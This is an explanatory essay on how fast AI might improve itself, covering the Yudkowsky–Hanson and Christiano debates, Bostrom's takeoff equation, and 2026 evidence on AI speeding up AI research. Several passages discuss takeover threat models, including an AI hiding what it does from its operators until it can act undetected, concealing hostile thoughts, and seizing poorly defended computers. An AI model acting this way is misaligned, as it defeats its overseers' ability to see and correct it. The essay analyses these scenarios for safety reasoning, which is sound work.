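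Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. He made a similar point about chip designers, who also use their own products. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) guessed that much better computers would shorten the time Intel took to double the number of transistors on a chip from 18 months to perhaps 17, and much worse ones would lengthen it to perhaps 19, because computing speed was not what limited its engineers. In his view, they were limited by their own thinking, which an AI doing that work would improve. Hanson replied that he saw no reason for AIs to gain more from their earlier successes than human tool-making teams do.

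They also disagreed about hardware overhang, existing computing power that better software could use at once. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that hardware had advanced far more than AI theory, so getting AI right could cause a sudden jump in capability. If a human-level program needs only a thousandth of its owner's computers, the owner can run a thousand copies on the first day. A long wait for the right software would make the takeoff sharper, because hardware would keep improving. If the software came early, the hardware would barely be enough, and progress would wait for better chips.

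Hanson thought that progress in algorithms mostly follows progress in hardware. In his view, good ideas are often available early but only work once computers are cheap enough. If so, software never falls far behind hardware, and little spare computing capacity builds up.

### One insight or thousands

Hanson also argued from the few past transitions that changed the world economy's growth rate. By his account, the winners' advantage has shrunk over time. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival form, whereas farming and industry spread far more evenly. Hanson thought this was mainly because information now leaks more easily, partly because competitors share standards. Yudkowsky thought that farming was too modest an innovation to compare with AI, and that the emergence of human brains was a better precedent. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later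 account of these debates, he also objects to extrapolating from the pace of human engineers. Minds running a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so he saw no reason for their next generation of chips to take the usual year and a half. But such minds would still have to wait for factories and experiments, so the real speed-up would be much smaller.

Hanson doubted a hard takeoff primarily because of his view of the brain, according to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with him (Open Philanthropy, 2016). He believed the brain has many modules with different structures, and that a single mental task draws on several of them. On this view, an AI would need thousands of separate improvements to become better at most things, more than any small team could make. He compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to a medieval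 blacksmith forging himself an "industry" and waving it about in the town square.

The best answer to this, described in the same notes, is that a finished AI could be as complicated as Hanson thought but get that complexity from a small set of learning algorithms. Its makers would only have to discover the algorithms, which would then learn the thousands of details. If that is right, one team's insight could improve performance almost everywhere at once.

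Hanson still had an argument from trade and copying that doesn't depend on how the brain works. He argued that the best competitor finishes further ahead of the rest when competitors start with unequal resources, when each win makes the next easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. The gap narrows when firms need one another's products, share standards or can copy what works. A firm that keeps its improvements to itself also gives up the money it could earn by selling them.

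Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own. For instance, an AI could seize the poorly defended computers on the internet and keep its rivals off them. He also thought competitors who share values are more likely to share information. Engelbart could share the mouse with fellow scientists, but AI teams that wanted different futures would have less reason to cooperate. The two sides agreed on what would make a takeoff local, but not on how strongly each factor would apply to AI.

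### Bostrom's equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question of speed into a general form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort each further gain takes. If optimization power stays the same and the next gain takes twice as much effort as the last, progress is half as fast.

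Bostrom's "crossover" is the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. From then on, effort rises with intelligence. If effort is cI, where I is intelligence and c is a constant, and recalcitrance is a constant k, then dI/dt = (c/k)I, and intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, each doubling takes less time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it offsets the growing effort, and intelligence grows linearly.

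We can't use the equation to predict which of these outcomes is most likely, because we can measure recalcitrance only by observing how much progress a given effort produces. In the equation's terms, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed in 2008 about recalcitrance. Yudkowsky expected it to stay low long enough for an explosion, whereas Hanson expected a single project to run out of easy gains quickly and need those made by others.

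AI Impacts, a research group, reports that Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. None of these ranges covers a takeoff lasting several weeks. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, and he expected that if the projects did not collaborate, the leader would probably go through takeoff alone. He reasoned from nuclear weapons and rockets, which countries often developed several years apart.

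A takeoff becomes local most easily when it is shorter than the leader's head start. A project that has a three-month lead and takes off in two weeks finishes before its nearest rival begins. If its takeoff lasts five years instead, the rival begins when only a twentieth of that time has passed. Hanson objected to Bostrom that the leader would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Rivals would also be using AI to improve AI, so a feedback loop alone would not give the leader that advantage.

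### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano replaced the vague terms with a test that anyone could apply afterwards. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year. He also expected output to double over eight years before it doubled over two.

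Christiano expects a slower takeoff, mainly for economic reasons. Before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one that is still very valuable. If it makes sense to raise a sum of money for an AI that could take over the world, it would have made sense six months earlier to raise half that sum for an AI that could only transform it. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

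The test measures output, which is an unreliable guide to ability. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't, and points out that AI could develop gradually yet have little effect on total output until shortly before it takes over. In an invented example, the AI-driven part quadruples every year while the rest grows by 3 per cent. Four years before the start of the first year in which total output doubles, AI accounts for 0.2 per cent of the economy. By the start of that year it accounts for a third, but total output has risen by only 67 per cent. Output therefore hasn't doubled over four years before it doubles in one, so this steady growth counts as a fast takeoff under the test.

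### Where Christiano and Yudkowsky parted in 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff Speeds* passage by passage, then argued about it with Christiano in an online chat, and they published the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at its usual few per cent a year until a superintelligent AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought regulation would keep cleverer products off the market, so they would barely raise measured output. He gave vaccines as an example, because people could already design one in a day and spent most of the remaining time getting permission to sell it.

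Returning to the chimpanzees, Christiano argued that evolution had not been selecting for skill at science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve both. AI companies do select for usefulness, and they would take any such easy gain as soon as it appeared. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the chimpanzee to a company that has brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Yudkowsky answered that whatever evolution was selecting for, it had shown that a modest change in design can yield very broad ability. Christiano's argument is stronger as long as developers know where to find the gains, but if they don't, commercial pressure won't help them find those gains early.

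This dispute stemmed from a disagreement about how inventions happen. Yudkowsky thought that major advances often start as odd prototypes at the edge of a field, where nobody else has invested much. His examples were the first atomic pile, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. He added that no earlier cryptocurrency had 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano replied that AlphaGo resulted from a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had been leading, and that nobody could repeat this in an industry that had already spent trillions on research. He conceded that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total research spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

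Christiano expected AI at some point to double the speed of AI research, then perhaps double it again after six months and again three months after that. He argued that any AI capable of an intelligence explosion in a day would have had a predecessor, years earlier, capable of one in a month, and that the predecessor would have exploded first. Yudkowsky thought AI might go from mediocre to excellent at self-improvement in a month or an hour. He compared this to the tiny change that takes a nuclear pile past k = 1, the point above which its chain reaction grows.

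Yudkowsky also gave a reason to expect a sudden change in behaviour even if ability rose smoothly. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing would have a strong reason to wait, because its operators would catch the other 5 per cent. Once it could hide everything, it could act, and the operators would see a long quiet period followed by a catastrophe.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a bet but didn't find one. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky wouldn't rule that out, but agreed that such growth would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own. Yudkowsky made few distinctive predictions about the years before the catastrophe, so his view is hard to test in advance.

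### The record to October 2026

No local takeoff has happened, and the leading developers remain close together. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scored both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026). Later that month, it gave a newer Anthropic model 58 in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026) that Xiaomi, a Chinese company, claimed 46.3 for a model that anyone can download. This is roughly what Hanson's argument about copying predicts.

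It is weaker evidence about a future takeoff, because a lead of a few weeks would be decisive if the takeoff lasted days. Rankings also mostly cover released models. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation that prototypes would be well ahead of products.

Hanson was less accurate about how AI would be built. He expected machine minds to begin as copies of human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. He also expected AI to need thousands of separately invented modules, but one family of training methods now produces systems that write software, prove theorems and translate. That supports the answer in Open Philanthropy's notes, although getting these methods to work has taken many small engineering improvements.

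Yudkowsky's overhang has not appeared in the form he described in 2008, with computers sitting idle until someone found the right theory. AI has improved as companies bought huge amounts of hardware. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026). A smaller overhang remains possible, because a company that has trained a model can use the same computers to run many copies of it.

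The spending rose steeply, as Christiano forecast, but without the tenfold leap that would have moved him towards Yudkowsky's view. It also counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a neglected prototype, because the most capable systems have come from the best-funded part of the field. Yudkowsky had allowed for this but thought it less likely.

Christiano's figures for particular products were much too low. He suggested that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, might quickly reach less than $10 million a year in income and then double annually, which would give at most about $320 million by 2026. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about 200 times that. The two figures cover different products, but if programming tools brought in even 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, they would be well above his estimate.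 He also expected Nvidia's markup on its chips to erode. Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026) that sales were still growing fast, though sales alone don't reveal the markup.

Whether progress has been smooth depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests in one index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before, and the pace has since stayed close to that. Progress on single tests looks far more abrupt. *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, reported a best AI score of 0.5 per cent on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve completely. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported 62.7 per cent. Christiano had expected AI to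 move slowly through the human range on many tasks, but it did not on this one.

An AI can improve at a steady rate and still change society suddenly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. The step from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while the step from 66 to 200 transforms society.

Christiano's main test has not been settled. World output is still growing by a few per cent a year, far below the 19 per cent that a four-year doubling requires. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Yudkowsky expected such a lag in a regulated, slow-moving economy, but Christiano's forecast also allows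 it at this stage. Events would favour Christiano if AI raised world growth to 10 per cent in a year, and Yudkowsky if an AI far beyond human ability arrived while growth was still ordinary.

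## How strongly AI speeds up AI research today

World output is a late and indirect sign of a takeoff, because AI would speed up its own development well before it changed the whole economy. A more direct sign is how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next one. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures on this from their own research teams. Most of the figures measure how much work AI does, but the growth model depends on how much faster research goes as a result. The two can differ widely if something other than labour limits research.

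### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI research needs both thinking and computers to test ideas on. If AI supplied unlimited thinking while the number of computers stayed the same, research might speed up enormously or hardly at all, depending on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. (Tadepalli used the same measure for swapping one research task for another.) If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a shortage of computers, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits how much research can speed up.

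Suppose the two inputs matter equally and a lab multiplies its thinking by 100 without buying any computers. If σ is 2, its effective research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it rises 1.98-fold, and no amount of thinking can more than double the original effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for an explosion driven by software alone. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is r > 1, as in the growth model. If σ is below 1, research effort stops rising, so growth can explode only if ideas become easier to find as the software improves. But if ideas did become easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

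They estimated σ from the choices of four laboratories (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek). Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. Computing per employee rose by about 2.58 per cent for every 1 per cent that wages rose relative to the price of computing, which gives a σ of about 2.58, well above 1.

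Whitfill and Wu then tried a different measure. A method that helps a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models rather than raw computing power. As those models grew, the price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. The laboratories still spent a rising share of their money on computing, as firms do when they can't manage without an input. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is worthless without extra experiments.

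Both estimates rest on 27 yearly observations and a good deal of guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they relied on one news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every laboratory, in every year, used a third as much computing for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate by Epoch AI for the same company and year, with 90 per cent of research and development computing going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The fixed ratio weakens the version with large experiments most, because it amounts to assuming that the number of such experiments never changed. The version with raw computing power has better data, but allowing for model size changed the 2.58, which should not have happened if that version were right.

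AI might also loosen the constraint by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could reliably predict a large model's behaviour from one a thousandth of its size, they could run a thousand experiments with the compute they now use for one.

OpenAI's records suggest that computing power was scarce in 2026. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model after finding preliminary evidence of critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power devoted to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59 per cent the following week, and work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, but this doesn't settle whether better thinking could have made up for the shortage.

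Limited computing power may also reduce the benefit of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that past algorithmic improvements helped mainly in very large training runs. In their extreme example, an improvement helps only if there is enough training compute to exploit it. In that case, if companies stopped adding computers, models would stop improving even if AI researchers kept finding better algorithms.

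### Delays, human steps and harder problems

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines several other obstacles in one ratio, which plays the same role as k in a nuclear pile:

R = χa / h

In the formula R = aχ/h, a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system, and h is the rate at which research gets harder as AI improves. If R is above 1, the effect of a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next, and if R is below 1, it fades. If a is 3 and h is 2, for example, R is 1.5 when the whole benefit reaches the next system, but 0.9 when the laboratory loses 40 per cent of it in testing and review.

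People don't necessarily slow the loop. χ stays high if a team quickly checks and adopts AI-written work. Even a fully autonomous system has a low χ if its results keep failing their tests. But human steps can become a constraint as the volume of work grows. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a new bottleneck once AI was producing much more of the company's code. Amdahl's law describes this limit on the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If review takes a tenth of a project's time and everything else becomes instantaneous, the project still takes a tenth of its original time.

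Anthropic responded by having its AI model, Claude, review proposed changes too. The company estimates that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past incidents on its chatbot site. That relieves some of the pressure on human reviewers, but they would still have had to find the rest.

In Burtsev's model, the delay before an improvement returns as a better research system limits how fast an advantage can grow, though it doesn't affect whether R exceeds 1. However fast the research itself becomes, the advantage can grow by at most a factor of R during each delay. Burtsev uses half a year as a plausible delay. An advantage would need almost two years to double with R at 1.2, and six months with R at 2. Ord's minimum generation time has a similar effect.

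Growing difficulty can end the process. Within one approach to AI, h rises as improvements run out, and R eventually falls below 1. A new architecture or training method could raise R again, so progress might come in several bursts.

Burtsev ran the model with illustrative values to compare cases. Without feedback, 72 years pass between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. Weak feedback that never brings R above 1 cuts this to 53 years, and the strongest feedback cuts it to less than six months. These aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured a, χ or h. But the comparison shows that AI could speed up research a good deal without R ever rising above 1.

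So fast progress is poor evidence of self-amplification. Extra money, staff and computers speed up research without changing R, at least in the simplest version of the model. And a system whose R has only just passed 1 amplifies its gains so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary growth.

Looking at one company at a time could also mislead. Suppose two labs each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's papers and tools. Neither could sustain an explosion alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. Such an explosion would spread across the field, as Hanson expected, instead of staying inside one project.

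### Counting the work that AI does

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

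In March 2026 the company also asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then its best model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Other evidence suggests it may have been much lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a 2025 experiment in which AI tools made engineers less productive.

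METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report, and concluded that it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. It also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Tadepalli's model supports that objection, because an explosion can happen in the model while people still do some tasks.

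Even a reliable figure for AI's share of the research wouldn't show how much AI speeds it up. If AI took over a quarter of a company's work and people spent the time they saved on the rest, the company would get through about a third more work, provided it had enough computers. The gain would be larger if the AI also worked faster than people, and smaller if people had to spend much of the saved time checking its results.

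On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

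According to the announcement, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. As recently as May, its agents had run for less total time than its people had worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, and not how many researchers they could replace. Because it counts running time, an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem.

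The number of experiments per active experimenter comes closer to measuring research. It reached a record in August, though OpenAI began tracking it only in January 2025. The company's computing power also grew significantly over that time, so researchers could have run more experiments even without better agents.

### From set tasks to choosing problems

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against assuming that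 real training would speed up by the same amount. Comparisons between models, and between models and people, are more reliable.

A large gain on one step can also produce a much smaller gain overall. If a training process has two steps that each use half the computing, cutting the computing for one of them by a factor of 52 only roughly halves the total. Some steps have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt, in which AI quickly improves the steps it is good at and progress then stalls unless AI starts improving the others. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures.

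In April 2026 Anthropic also described a longer experiment, in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured progress by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, and the computing cost about $18,000.

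The agents proposed and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, which illustrates why researchers may need large, expensive experiments even when their ideas are good.

A model's skill at choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off on a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It judged the model's answer better in 51 per cent of comparisons for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

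The test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. So the rise from 51 to 64 per cent is some evidence that Claude's judgement is getting better, but the 64 per cent doesn't mean it is better than a researcher's.

At OpenAI, too, agents were better at carrying out tasks than at working without guidance. OpenAI reports that their success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but that more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The success rates come from an AI classifier and leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. They also cover only the tasks that researchers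 chose to hand over, probably ones they thought an agent could do.

The more research depends on judgement, the more Claude's need for guidance matters. Anthropic argues that AI advances mostly when researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and only rarely through flashes of insight. It says Claude is good at this kind of trial and error. Even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people could set directions and leave nearly everything else to it.

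Anthropic's argument makes a large speed-up plausible, but it doesn't do the same for an explosion. If setting directions takes 5 per cent of the work and still only people can do it, research can become at most 20 times faster, and that would be a one-time gain. For acceleration to continue, the share that only people can do would have to keep shrinking. The judgement tests are evidence about whether it is.

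### Three elasticities and a threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how strong the loop would have to be. They use elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. AI progress keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power if the product of three elasticities exceeds 1:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

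Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research, the growth model's r, in much the same way as Tadepalli did. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.

Capability is measured here with Epoch AI's index. In data on past models, a model's score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of algorithmic efficiency, or about 4.5 points each time efficiency doubles.

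Almost no evidence exists on how research effort responds to AI capability, but we can calculate how strong the response would need to be for AI progress to sustain itself. With a return of 1, doubling a company's research effort makes its algorithms twice as efficient and raises its models' scores by 4.5 points. This feedback loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again, which requires each point to raise it by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

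The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If AI's effect on productivity rose from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would mean only about 4 per cent per point.

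Like r, the threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate. The table shows what the same formula gives for some of them, with research inputs still tripling each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | about 18% |
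| 3-fold | 1.00 | about 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | about 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | about 7% |

If the tenfold estimate were right, the 9 per cent gain would already exceed the threshold, but faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. Outsiders can't tell how much this matters because they don't know how much of OpenAI's research spending goes to those agents.

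The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first 8 of the 16 points made Anthropic's staff 30 per cent more productive in total, and the last 8 accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, each recent point would be worth about 15 per cent. The loop could therefore have reached the threshold recently despite the lower average, but only if the gain per point has risen steeply.

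Another way to estimate the missing elasticity makes that seem less likely. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the response of research effort equals γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI, where γ compares the value of better AI with the value of more AI. Older studies imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 per cent threshold. At 0.15, it would have to spend about the whole budget. No company publishes this share, and the estimates of γ are out of date, but by these estimates a company that still spends most of its research money on salaries and experiments would fall short.

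AI could also cross the threshold without getting much better at most other work, because the loop needs only the abilities that help to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow abilities from the broad ones that make AI useful across the economy. Progress could accelerate in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while staying slow in work that depends on scarce data or judgement. Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal figures would then rise steeply with little effect on most people's jobs. Narrow progress might still lead to broad progress, for example if AI researchers discovered an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

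On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the money that AI earns. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more computers and data, which improve AI further. These loops would make acceleration easier to sustain, though they work more slowly than the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the loops could break down if spending outgrew the economy or the public objected. Developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

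The companies could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms have improved since 2024, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Estimating the missing elasticity would require an experiment that compares what some researchers achieve with a newer model to what others achieve with an older one.

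### What researchers expect and why others doubt it

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers brought up limited computing power in 11 interviews and limited data in 5.

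Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, a distinction that also appears in the companies' figures. Most of them expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two saw a slightly different difficulty, which was telling good ideas from bad ones once an AI has produced many of both. Lenat had this problem with Eurisko, whose bad rules he removed by hand each morning.

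Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. This split doesn't show which side is right. The company researchers see unreleased systems and have watched earlier doubts turn out wrong, but companies also attract believers and have investors to impress. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember AI's broken promises.

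Field and colleagues invited 182 people to get their 25 participants, and found 10 of those through personal contacts and recommendations, so the numbers can't represent the whole field. The interviews also took place in August and September 2025, before nearly all of the measurements from inside the companies.

In an August 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. By May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was giving a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. His forecast concerns a different event, and his company has a stake in the outcome.

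Anthropic also extrapolates from the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete on its own, which has been doubling about every four months. If that continues, in 2027 AI could complete tasks that take a person weeks. The trend doesn't show whether completing such tasks would speed up research enough to pass the threshold.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes the broadest case against an intelligence explosion. He argues that no system has ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement, and that experiments aimed at it produced modest gains for a cycle or two before levelling off. People, not models, came up with every major architectural advance between 2023 and 2025. He adds that if AI were automating its own progress, each gain should need less human effort and computing, yet companies have had to spend more and more.

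His figures are weaker evidence of the rising cost than they seem. He compares annual research spending, which grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, with yearly gains on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so models have less room to improve as they approach that limit. Epoch AI's index, which has no maximum score, rose faster after April 2024 than before.

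El Louadi's argument from smooth curves is also inconclusive. He takes the steady relation between computing power and performance as a sign that nothing self-amplifying is happening, but in Burtsev's model a loop just past the threshold for self-amplification would look much the same. His evidence also stops in November 2025, before agents designed all the experiments in Anthropic's supervision study. His central point has held up better. AI has improved while companies greatly increased their spending on staff and computers, and nobody has shown that progress would keep accelerating if that spending stopped growing.

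## The argument for preparing for the fastest takeoff

Nobody knows whether AI can sustain its own improvement, or how fast a takeoff would go if it did. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that designers should prepare for a hard takeoff anyway. He also thought a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, but his argument doesn't depend on that forecast, only on which mistakes a designer could safely make.

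### What a cautious designer assumes

Yudkowsky used the example of a toll bridge. A cautious owner estimating the bridge's income assumes that half the expected number of people will drive across, while a cautious engineer deciding how strong to make it assumes that ten times the expected number will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

Forecasters and designers of AI differ in the same way. A forecaster who wants to avoid exaggeration assumes slow progress with people in charge. For a designer that assumption is reckless, because safeguards that rely on it will fail if progress is fast. Yudkowsky set the two kinds of caution side by side:

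| | Cautious for a forecaster | Cautious for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI changes itself | Slowly, with human help or real-world trials | Rapidly, with no human input |
| What can start a takeoff | An AI near human intelligence | A self-modifying program without general intelligence |
| Length of the takeoff | Months or years to pass the human level | Hours or weeks to superintelligence |
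| What Friendliness must survive | Minor changes in intelligence and outlook | Drastic changes in both |
| The AI's power | It needs human cooperation to survive | It has its own advanced nanotechnology |
| Errors | Someone can switch off the first version | The first version must make no unrecoverable error |

Yudkowsky also wanted the designer to make other assumptions, including that the hardware is faulty, that the programmers make fundamental philosophical errors, and that the AI could probably hide hostile thoughts. The last assumption looks less extreme now that the most capable AIs are opaque neural networks. But that change also makes one of the milder assumptions more plausible, that the AI is a neural network that can't inspect itself. He counted this as an easier case because such an AI would lack the skill to rewrite its own goals.

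He gave two reasons for designing to the harsher assumptions. A minivan can cross a bridge designed for tanks, but a tank can't safely cross one designed for minivans. Similarly, an AI that stays Friendly when it has advanced nanotechnology would probably stay Friendly when it runs a city's traffic lights.

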